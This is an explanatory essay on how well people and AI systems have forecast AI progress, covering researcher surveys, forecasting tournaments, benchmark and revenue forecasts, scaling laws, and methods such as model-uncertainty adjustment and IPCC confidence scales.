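"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" asked some AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. The survey asked other researchers about full automation of labor, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

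An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Anyone with a consistent model should give nearly the same date for machines doing every task and machines doing every job, but the forecasts are 69 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Since the researchers were randomly assigned their questions, the two groups should have had similar beliefs on average.

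Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other jobs, and a request to think of a job that machines would be among the last to master. Having just thought of such a job may have led people to give a later date.

Even the form of the answer mattered. Half of the respondents got three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half got three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The survey also asked how far AI had come toward human-level performance in each respondent's own area during their career, which gives another date if that pace continues. Here are the results:

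| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents supply the years | 17 |
| Own research area, extending its past pace | 19 (median date) |
| Every task, both forms combined | 24 |
| Every task, respondents supply the probabilities | 34 |
| Every occupation, both forms combined | 93 |

Probably few respondents had worked out a date before the survey. Most seem to have come up with one on the spot, based on whatever the question brought to mind.

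The year 2047 also may not be a typical researcher's date, because Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gave the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight. With that weighting, the median researcher gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of researchers gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048.

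Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Little more than a year later, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, it had moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Many forecasters evidently changed their minds at once in response to the same news.

### A mathematics problem expected to last until 2054

The survey's newest round, with more than 1,000 researchers, dates from December 2024 and came out in 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In 2000, a mathematics institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

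AI seems to have done it about 28 years early. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, according to The Washington Post. In September, an AI system produced an apparent solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

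Forecasters who answered later did only slightly better. In June 2026, the 17 forecasters on *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of December 2035, though they gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. Their question was also stricter, because the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof.

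Todd himself had given the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In his unwritten model, there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. The gap turned out to be small, and he could not have learned its size from data on past test scores.

### The 2022 tournament

A tournament gives people a reason to be accurate, which a survey usually doesn't. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

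By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report, finds that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all 38.

On AI, both groups expected too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had put on what then happened:

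| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four events in the table aren't independent, because faster progress in language models raises all four scores together. If they were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Because they are linked, the table is closer to one large surprise than to four. It is still evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI. The superforecasters may have been misled by assuming that most things will change slowly, a habit that serves them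 well in politics.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of debate. If the groups had differed mainly because each knew facts that the other didn't, the debate should have brought them closer. They more likely had different models of how the world responds to a new technology, and a few years of test scores can't show which model is right about the end of the century.

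### What LEAP's 23% measured

In 2025 the institute started LEAP, a panel that answers new questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with good records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives results from 339 experts.

Forecasters gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This seems to have happened well before the deadline, so the forecast doesn't look wrong. But if the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so nobody who relied on the forecast would have planned for it to happen in 2026.

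Readers can easily mistake what a panel has predicted. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. A reader pointed out that the panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

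Someone could answer 23% because she is certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario, or because she sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will pick it and a 77% chance that nobody will. In the first case, she doesn't expect progress that most of her colleagues would consider rapid. The institute corrected its description, but the original sentence is much easier to remember.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

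LEAP also includes questions about the near future, some of which already have answers. In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts, his own and several others with what had happened.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI had already reached 53% at the end of 2025.

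Most forecasters expected AI to have a three-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but AI passed that mark in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue (the current rate, scaled up to a year) of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have forecast well. "AI 2027" was also among the most accurate forecasts, though progress was somewhat slower than it predicted.

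Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasts of time horizons can be far off when they split the difference between two trends. Over 28 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 16-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 128-fold. Splitting the difference gives 5.5 doublings, or about 45-fold growth, which is nearly three times too low if the faster trend continues. That may have been a reasonable single best guess, but an interval that reflected the uncertainty would have had to include both 16 and 128, because the middle was never the most likely outcome.

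His other mistake was misjudging progress on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every four months, it reaches 32% after 16 months. Someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and assumed it would keep gaining two percentage points every four months would expect only 10%.

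Splitting the difference between trends is parameter error, since the forecaster has the right kind of curve and the wrong rate. Thinking in percentage points is structural error, because a straight line can't follow a doubling curve whatever slope she chooses. (Doubling can't be the whole story either, since no score can exceed 100%.)

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. The record is short, and he scored it himself. Three of his five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals and the other two predicted progress that was too slow, but his median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

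### Forecasts for 2025 that were mostly close

A different group made much more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI. The group expected unusually fast progress, and half thought machines would be able to do every task by 2030.

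| Measure, end of 2025 | Starting value given | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
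| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Timing helped make the FrontierMath forecast look almost perfect. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. o3 scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents raised the overall median to 40%.

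Revenue was the largest miss, partly because of starting-state error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, revenue was already about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth from the old figure, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold from the newer one. On a logarithmic scale, the old starting figure and the low growth forecast each account for about half of the error.

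The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was too high. Some respondents had reasoned that scores rise quickly once they are in the middle of the range, and that forecast was close to the highest score they thought possible, but progress slowed before scores reached it.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work, so accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 don't show whose long-range model is better.

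These forecasters have had the least chance to test their assumptions about how AI's abilities translate into economic effects. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but a forecaster who always predicts no change would also have been right. The lack of a large effect is consistent with the surprise about revenue, since $100 billion a year is only about a third of one percent of the American economy.

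The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents answered separate questions about how fast AI will improve and what would happen to growth, jobs and inequality if it did. Answers to the second question are conditional projections, so if growth in 2030 differs from the forecasts, readers will be able to see whether the economists misjudged AI progress or its effect on the economy.

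### AI systems as forecasters of science

AI systems can also answer forecasting questions, and they were trained on far more text than any panelist has read. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested six systems on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. For each system, the main results cover advances published after its training data ended.

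The systems were good at picking how an advance would come about. GPT-5.4, the best of them, chose the right approach out of four 79% of the time. But the systems were poor at predicting whether a stated advance would happen at all. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, while always answering no would have scored 57%. The systems were also overconfident. Letting them search for older material helped but didn't fully solve these problems.

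All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months depending on the model. For example, GPT-5.4 expected a particular finding about opioid drugs in November 2029, but scientists published it in December 2025.

Some of this lateness comes from the design of the test, because every advance in the date questions had happened by March 2026. Suppose there are 100 possible advances, each equally likely to arrive in any year from 2025 to 2034. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each one a median date around the end of 2029. If a researcher scores her only on the advances that arrived in 2025, she looks more than four years late on each. Llama 3.3 had the smallest error on dates but was the worst at choosing the right approach, so a good date score may reflect a habit of guessing early dates more than any knowledge of science. All six systems are also behind the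 best ones now available.

The survey of AI researchers has the same problem. In 2026, a forecast of 2054 can be shown to be too late if the milestone has already been reached, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2054 has passed. Questions about a fixed date, such as the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, avoid this because the result shows whether the forecast was too high or too low.

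### What averaging can't remove

Averaging forecasts, like averaging models, does not remove errors they share. If a group expects some milestone 20 years too late on average, and individual forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 years, one forecaster is typically off by the square root of 20² + 15², or 25 years. The average of 100 forecasters is off by the square root of 20² + 1.5², or just over 20 years, and averaging 10,000 would barely reduce the error further.

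AI forecasts suggest that forecasters share a large error, since they read about the same new models and look at the same charts. In early 2025 they all had to guess whether the faster trend would last. If half had trusted the old trend and half the new one, their average would have matched Todd's compromise.

Combining forecasts from different groups helps only if the groups err in different directions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal at 2.3% and experts put it at 8.6%, so no weighted average of the two could exceed 8.6%.

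An error that respondents share also doesn't show up in the statistics that usually accompany a survey. Grace and colleagues note that their 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than their 2022 forecast because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it would be just as narrow if that opinion were 30 years off.

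*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* separates disagreement between experts from the uncertainty each expert reports. Separating them is more informative because experts can agree on a median and still be very unsure of it. But both may be small if all the experts leave out the same cause.

Moving the crowd's dates earlier improves a forecast only if the crowd keeps underestimating the pace of progress. In AI Digest's survey, the same people, in the same weeks, gave forecasts that were 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters also learn from their errors. If others have already made the corrections that Todd made at the end of 2025, moving their dates earlier would correct for the same mistake twice.

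## Whether forecasting AI resembles forecasting weather or climate

Weather forecasts are useful for about ten days, while several climate projections from the 1970s stayed accurate for decades. Writers on AI have compared AI forecasting with both, for different purposes.

### Who makes the comparison

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organization RAND, compare AI timeline models to "early-stage climate projection". In both fields the stakes are high, researchers understand the causes poorly, and the events are too rare to test forecasters regularly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues want AI timeline models to get the scrutiny that climate models get, with separate teams reproducing each other's results and looking for errors.

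Language models drafted most of RAND's text, and people directed, checked and revised it. The text cites works from 2020 and 2021 for its claim that the field has few independent models, and these works are older than Davidson's model and GATE. The claim still holds, because those two newer models share many assumptions with Biological Anchors.

Another passage is wrong. It describes the 69-year gap in the survey of AI researchers as a gap between full automation of labor and machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. The survey actually asked about every task, not most professions, so RAND's wording makes two nearly contradictory answers look consistent. (The report's summary has the right definition.)

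In CEPA's *An AI Indian Summer or Autumn Freeze*, Nicklas Lundblad, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the comparison to advise regulators. He likens short-term news, such as a muted reception for a new model, to weather, and AI's slow effect on jobs, education and security to climate. He wants laws that suit the slow effects. He also proposes scenarios like those for one, two and three degrees of warming, based on measures such as the share of jobs displaced. Such scenarios describe each level but leave out when the world will reach it, which is the hardest part to forecast.

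In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger Dynomight argues that detailed causal models suit the climate because scientists basically understand how its parts work and computers can calculate interactions that no brain could follow. Dynomight contrasts the climate with a trend that depends on questions such as whether Iran develops a nuclear weapon.

### Direction and timing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argue that its arrival is easier to foresee than its date. Their example, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on their website If Anyone Builds It, is the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first test was six years away.

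Scientists can project the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now, because climate is an average. People who compare forecasting AI to forecasting climate often cite this contrast, but it does not show that distant events are easier to forecast. The arrival of a technology is a single event, like the temperature in Paris at noon on July 1, 2100, and there is no set of arrivals to average.

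A single event can still be predictable in direction for a different reason. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in 10¹⁸. Physicists are this confident because they have measured the half-life on huge numbers of identical atoms. If there were a 10% chance that this atom was stable, the chance of decay within the hour could not exceed 90%, however short the half-life of the unstable kind.

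The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, as birds showed that flight was. But squirrels show that mammals can hibernate, and human hibernation was still one of the worst forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000. Szilard's warning is also a favorable example, since people remember the warnings that came true.

A forecast can be right about the direction of AI progress and still leave planners with a wide range of dates. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that forecasters on Metaculus in 2021 expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should act without waiting for a date.

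A forecast of the endpoint alone is also hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the same book on these grounds, arguing that no evidence can count against a theory that predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do and nothing about earlier ones. The paper addresses the claim that such systems would kill everyone, but its objection applies to other endpoints too. Climate models that project the temperature in 2100 also project it for 2040, so scientists can check them before 2100. The atom's half-life gives no intermediate predictions for a single atom, but physicists can test it on other atoms.

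### Comparing the features

| Feature | Weather | Global temperature | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known laws | Yes, except for small-scale processes | Yes for the energy budget, less so for clouds | Fitted trends only |
| Repeated outcomes | Every day | One planet, with a long record | None |
| Independent models | Several | Dozens, with some shared errors | A few, with many shared assumptions |
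| Separable outside inputs | Hardly needed for a ten-day forecast | Yes, mainly emissions | Partly, since progress attracts spending |
| Forecast changes the outcome | No | Slowly, through emissions | Possibly within a few years |

AI also compares badly on measurement, which the table leaves out. A degree means the same now as it did in 1970, but AI benchmarks become less informative as systems improve. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test from the 2022 tournament, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Human experts score about 90%, so the test can no longer separate the best systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

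### Scaling laws in place of physics

The nearest thing AI has to an energy budget is a scaling law, which relates the resources used to train a language model to how well it predicts text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, follows a simple curve when data and model size aren't the bottleneck:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%, since it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

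Scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, but they are curves that researchers fitted to results. The scaling exponent of 0.05 describes particular networks and data, whereas conservation of energy applies to any planet. In 2022 another team refitted the curves and concluded that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Scaling laws are therefore more like Wright's law for costs than like the laws of physics, and researchers can't use them to predict where the trend will end.

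A scaling law also relates loss to computation, not to time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected the latest year's progress to take about seven years.

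This break doesn't refute the scaling law, because OpenAI may have used more computation or found ways to get more from it, and the law predicts neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one reader of the figures who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration. The new slope also depends on few data points, since there are only 13 models.

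Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures because he considers them central to understanding AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. He recommends comparing companies by perplexity, which is the loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words.

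Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training but doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

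Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for open-weight models. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

A smooth fall in loss can also hide the sudden arrival of an ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80%, its success rate on the whole task rises only from 0.1% to 11%. If the rate on each step then rises to 95%, the rate on the whole task reaches 60%. Someone who sees only whether the task succeeds will think the ability appeared suddenly. Scoring each step would reveal the steady progress, but a forecaster has to know in advance which steps matter.

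How people use AI is also a separate question from what it can do. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Scaling laws also leave out AI's help with AI research. In a climate model, warming can release carbon that causes more warming, and modelers can study each step of that loop separately. AI researchers don't yet agree on whether AI's help with research explains the latest acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best capability score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger Nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had one about as large in late 2025.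 He suspects that both had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the second acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a rain forecast, a technology forecast can affect what it predicts. This is called reflexivity. In a well-known case, chipmakers used Moore's law as a schedule. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to its pace.

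The example of 1,000-fold growth shows how a forecaster could account for readers' reactions. At 2x a year, that growth takes ten years. Suppose investors read that forecast and spend more, so that the yearly growth factor becomes 2 + 5/W, where W is the published wait in years. Publishing "ten years" raises growth to 2.5x a year and shortens the wait to about 7.5 years. Publishing 7.5 raises growth again and shortens the wait to about 7.0. Only a forecast of about 6.9 years comes true after investors have read it. Forecasting is therefore still possible when the forecast affects the outcome, but the forecaster needs a model of how readers will respond, which is harder to test than a model of chips.

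OpenAI's loss figures are a documented case of a published AI trend changing what companies disclose. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki proposed that companies set limits based partly on loss, and that they not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. If companies adopt such limits, the curve will flatten, and forecasts that extended it will fail partly because people took them seriously. There is no evidence yet that the published trend has slowed anyone down.

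A limit could also make loss a worse guide to AI's abilities. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would then have more reason to improve their models through reinforcement learning, and the loss figures don't measure those improvements.

Forecasts and investment can also reinforce each other. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most are often the ones predicting the fastest progress. An analyst who treats their forecasts and spending as separate evidence may be counting one belief twice.

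Climate projections can change behavior too, so scientists make them conditional on emissions. A government that reads a projection may cut its coal use, but that doesn't change how much warming a ton of carbon dioxide causes. AI forecasters can similarly make their projections conditional on spending, but spending is harder to separate from its effects. Extra money also funds research, which changes how capable a system developers can build with a given amount of computation.

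### Outcomes that more computing power may not predict

Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard Law School, argues that AI can't forecast some social outcomes however good it becomes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he draws on a 1964 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that in a sufficiently complex system nobody can explain why events happened or predict what comes next. People respond to one another, so each additional influence affects many others, and nobody could collect enough data to follow them all.

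Sunstein's main evidence is a contest in which 160 research teams used years of data on families to predict how their lives would turn out. The Regulatory Review reports that the models did "only slightly better" than chance, but the contest's organizers actually compared the best entries with a simple model that used four facts about each family, and found little improvement. The result still supports his argument, since thousands of extra facts added almost nothing.

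But an individual life is like a day's weather. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Life insurers likewise stay in business without knowing when any one customer will die. Sunstein himself accepts that a powerful AI with rich data might give accurate probabilities even in a complex system, but he thinks the range will never become narrow enough to be useful for some questions.

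Surprises average out only when there are many cases and they don't all depend on the same decisions. Progress at the leading edge of AI depends on a handful of companies. If Nostalgebraist is right, one company's adoption of a new training method nearly doubled the pace of the whole industry in 2024, which is too large a surprise to average out.

### Which AI forecasts resemble which

Forecasts of computation, spending and cost most resemble climate projections. They predict totals across many purchases, in units whose meaning stays the same, and data centers take years to build. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Sarma and colleagues rate signals by how consistent and independent they are, not by how accurately they predict a date. They rate the robustness of trends in computation and investment as high, of scaling laws as medium and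 of specific dates for AGI as low. No physical law guarantees continued investment, however, so these forecasts should state the spending they assume.

Forecasts of next month's benchmark scores, or of which company will have the best model, are more like weather forecasts than climate forecasts. In late 2025, four companies released major models within 25 days, and each briefly took the lead. Nobody has equations for predicting these changes, but results arrive often enough for forecasters to learn how accurate their forecasts are.

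Forecasting when AI will first be able to do every task, and how it will then affect the economy, is unlike forecasting either weather or climate. No such AI has arrived before, so there is no record to show how often forecasters are right, and no known law connects a model's falling loss to the abilities that would matter most.

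## How to state confidence in a long-range AI forecast

Forecasters of advanced AI have no past arrivals to learn from, so they have to judge how far to trust their own models and state that judgment clearly. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and a forecaster can combine most of them.

### Adjusting for the chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a model gives a 4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by the end of 2030. That figure assumes that the model's structure is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drop this assumption by adding a second term:

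P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a forecaster's model gives an event a 4% chance. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the model's structure is right, and she would give the event a 30% chance if it were wrong. Her all-things-considered forecast is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.118, or about 12%, roughly three times the model's output.

The 30% has to come from outside the model, which can't calculate what happens when its own equations fail. She could take it from a model with different assumptions, from other forecasters, or from a count of how often events happened after similar models had called them unlikely. It deserves care because it supplies 9 of the 11.8 percentage points. Here is how the answer changes with both guesses:

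| Trust in the model's structure | 10% chance if it is wrong | 30% chance if it is wrong | 50% chance if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 17.0% | 27.0% |

The method gives only a rough number, but a forecaster who skips it and reports 4% is also guessing, because she assumes her model is certainly right.

Ord and colleagues devised this method of accounting for flawed arguments to assess catastrophes with tiny probabilities. If a safety report puts a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about one in a million. The correction is small for ordinary probabilities only if flawed arguments are rare. Ord and colleagues thought it hardly mattered there and might turn 10% into 10.001%, but they based their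 rough one in 1,000 chance of a flaw on how often journals retract biomedical papers. A model of AI progress over 15 years is far more likely to be wrong.

Careful calculations can still leave out something important. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and how well it conducts heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't include the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. A reviewer might have noticed that the physicists had left out lithium-7, but Kelvin could only have covered his omission by allowing for unknown errors.

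The AI Futures Project's model gave the speed-up inferred from METR's findings a chance of under 4%. The same adjustment would have at least tripled that chance, making the result less surprising, though still a surprise.

The adjustment can also lower a probability. If the model gives 60%, the outside estimate is 30%, and the forecaster puts 70% of the weight on the model, the result is 51%. Lifland's adjustment, for instance, made his forecast later than his model's. Forecasters choose both the weight and the outside estimate, so they can reach almost any answer they like. They should therefore publish the model's output next to the final number, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own weight and outside estimate.

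*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" to mean a world in which a model's assumptions are true and nothing happens that the model can't simulate. The paper describes two ways to decide how far to trust a model outside that world. When forecasters can test the model against hundreds of outcomes, as with tomorrow's weather, they can rely on its record. When the event is further away than the model is likely to stay in use, experts have to judge how the model relates to reality. AI timelines need expert judgment, since the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model within eight months.

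The IPCC's 2013 report is a good example of using expert judgment to state confidence in a model's forecast. Climate models gave a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the IPCC's scientists judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. If the distribution is bell-shaped, a true 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide as the models' range.

Nobody can check the two-thirds figure until 2100, and the scientists who chose it had worked on the models themselves. Reporting it is still more honest than reporting 90% as if the models were perfect. Thompson and Smith also suggest asking modelers whether, with 100 times the resources, they would refine this model's probabilities or build a better model. Those who would build a better one already doubt the current model's structure.

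### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for how probable something is and another for confidence. The five confidence levels are very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors choose a level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. According to the note, readers shouldn't treat confidence as a probability.

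To see why the second scale is useful, suppose two forecasters each give an event a 20% chance. One relies on a long record of similar events. The other has two rival models, one giving 2% and the other 38%, and gives them equal weight. If a test next year will show which model is right, the second forecaster's probability will move to 2% or 38%, while the first forecaster's will hardly change. A planner who can wait a year has much more reason to do so in the second case.

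The likelihood scale turns numbers into words, and readers often turn the words back into different numbers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers had meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the official scale, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word. The table combines the first two groups:

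| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | – | – |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | – | – |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | – | – |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the volunteers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting the numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

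*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a later study that found the same problem beyond one American campus, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers placed the IPCC's probability terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words helped.

Even IPCC authors don't fully separate the panel's confidence scale from its likelihood scale. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) found in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* that IPCC authors gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood word when it came with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence". They also cite interviews in which some authors treated the two scales as interchangeable.

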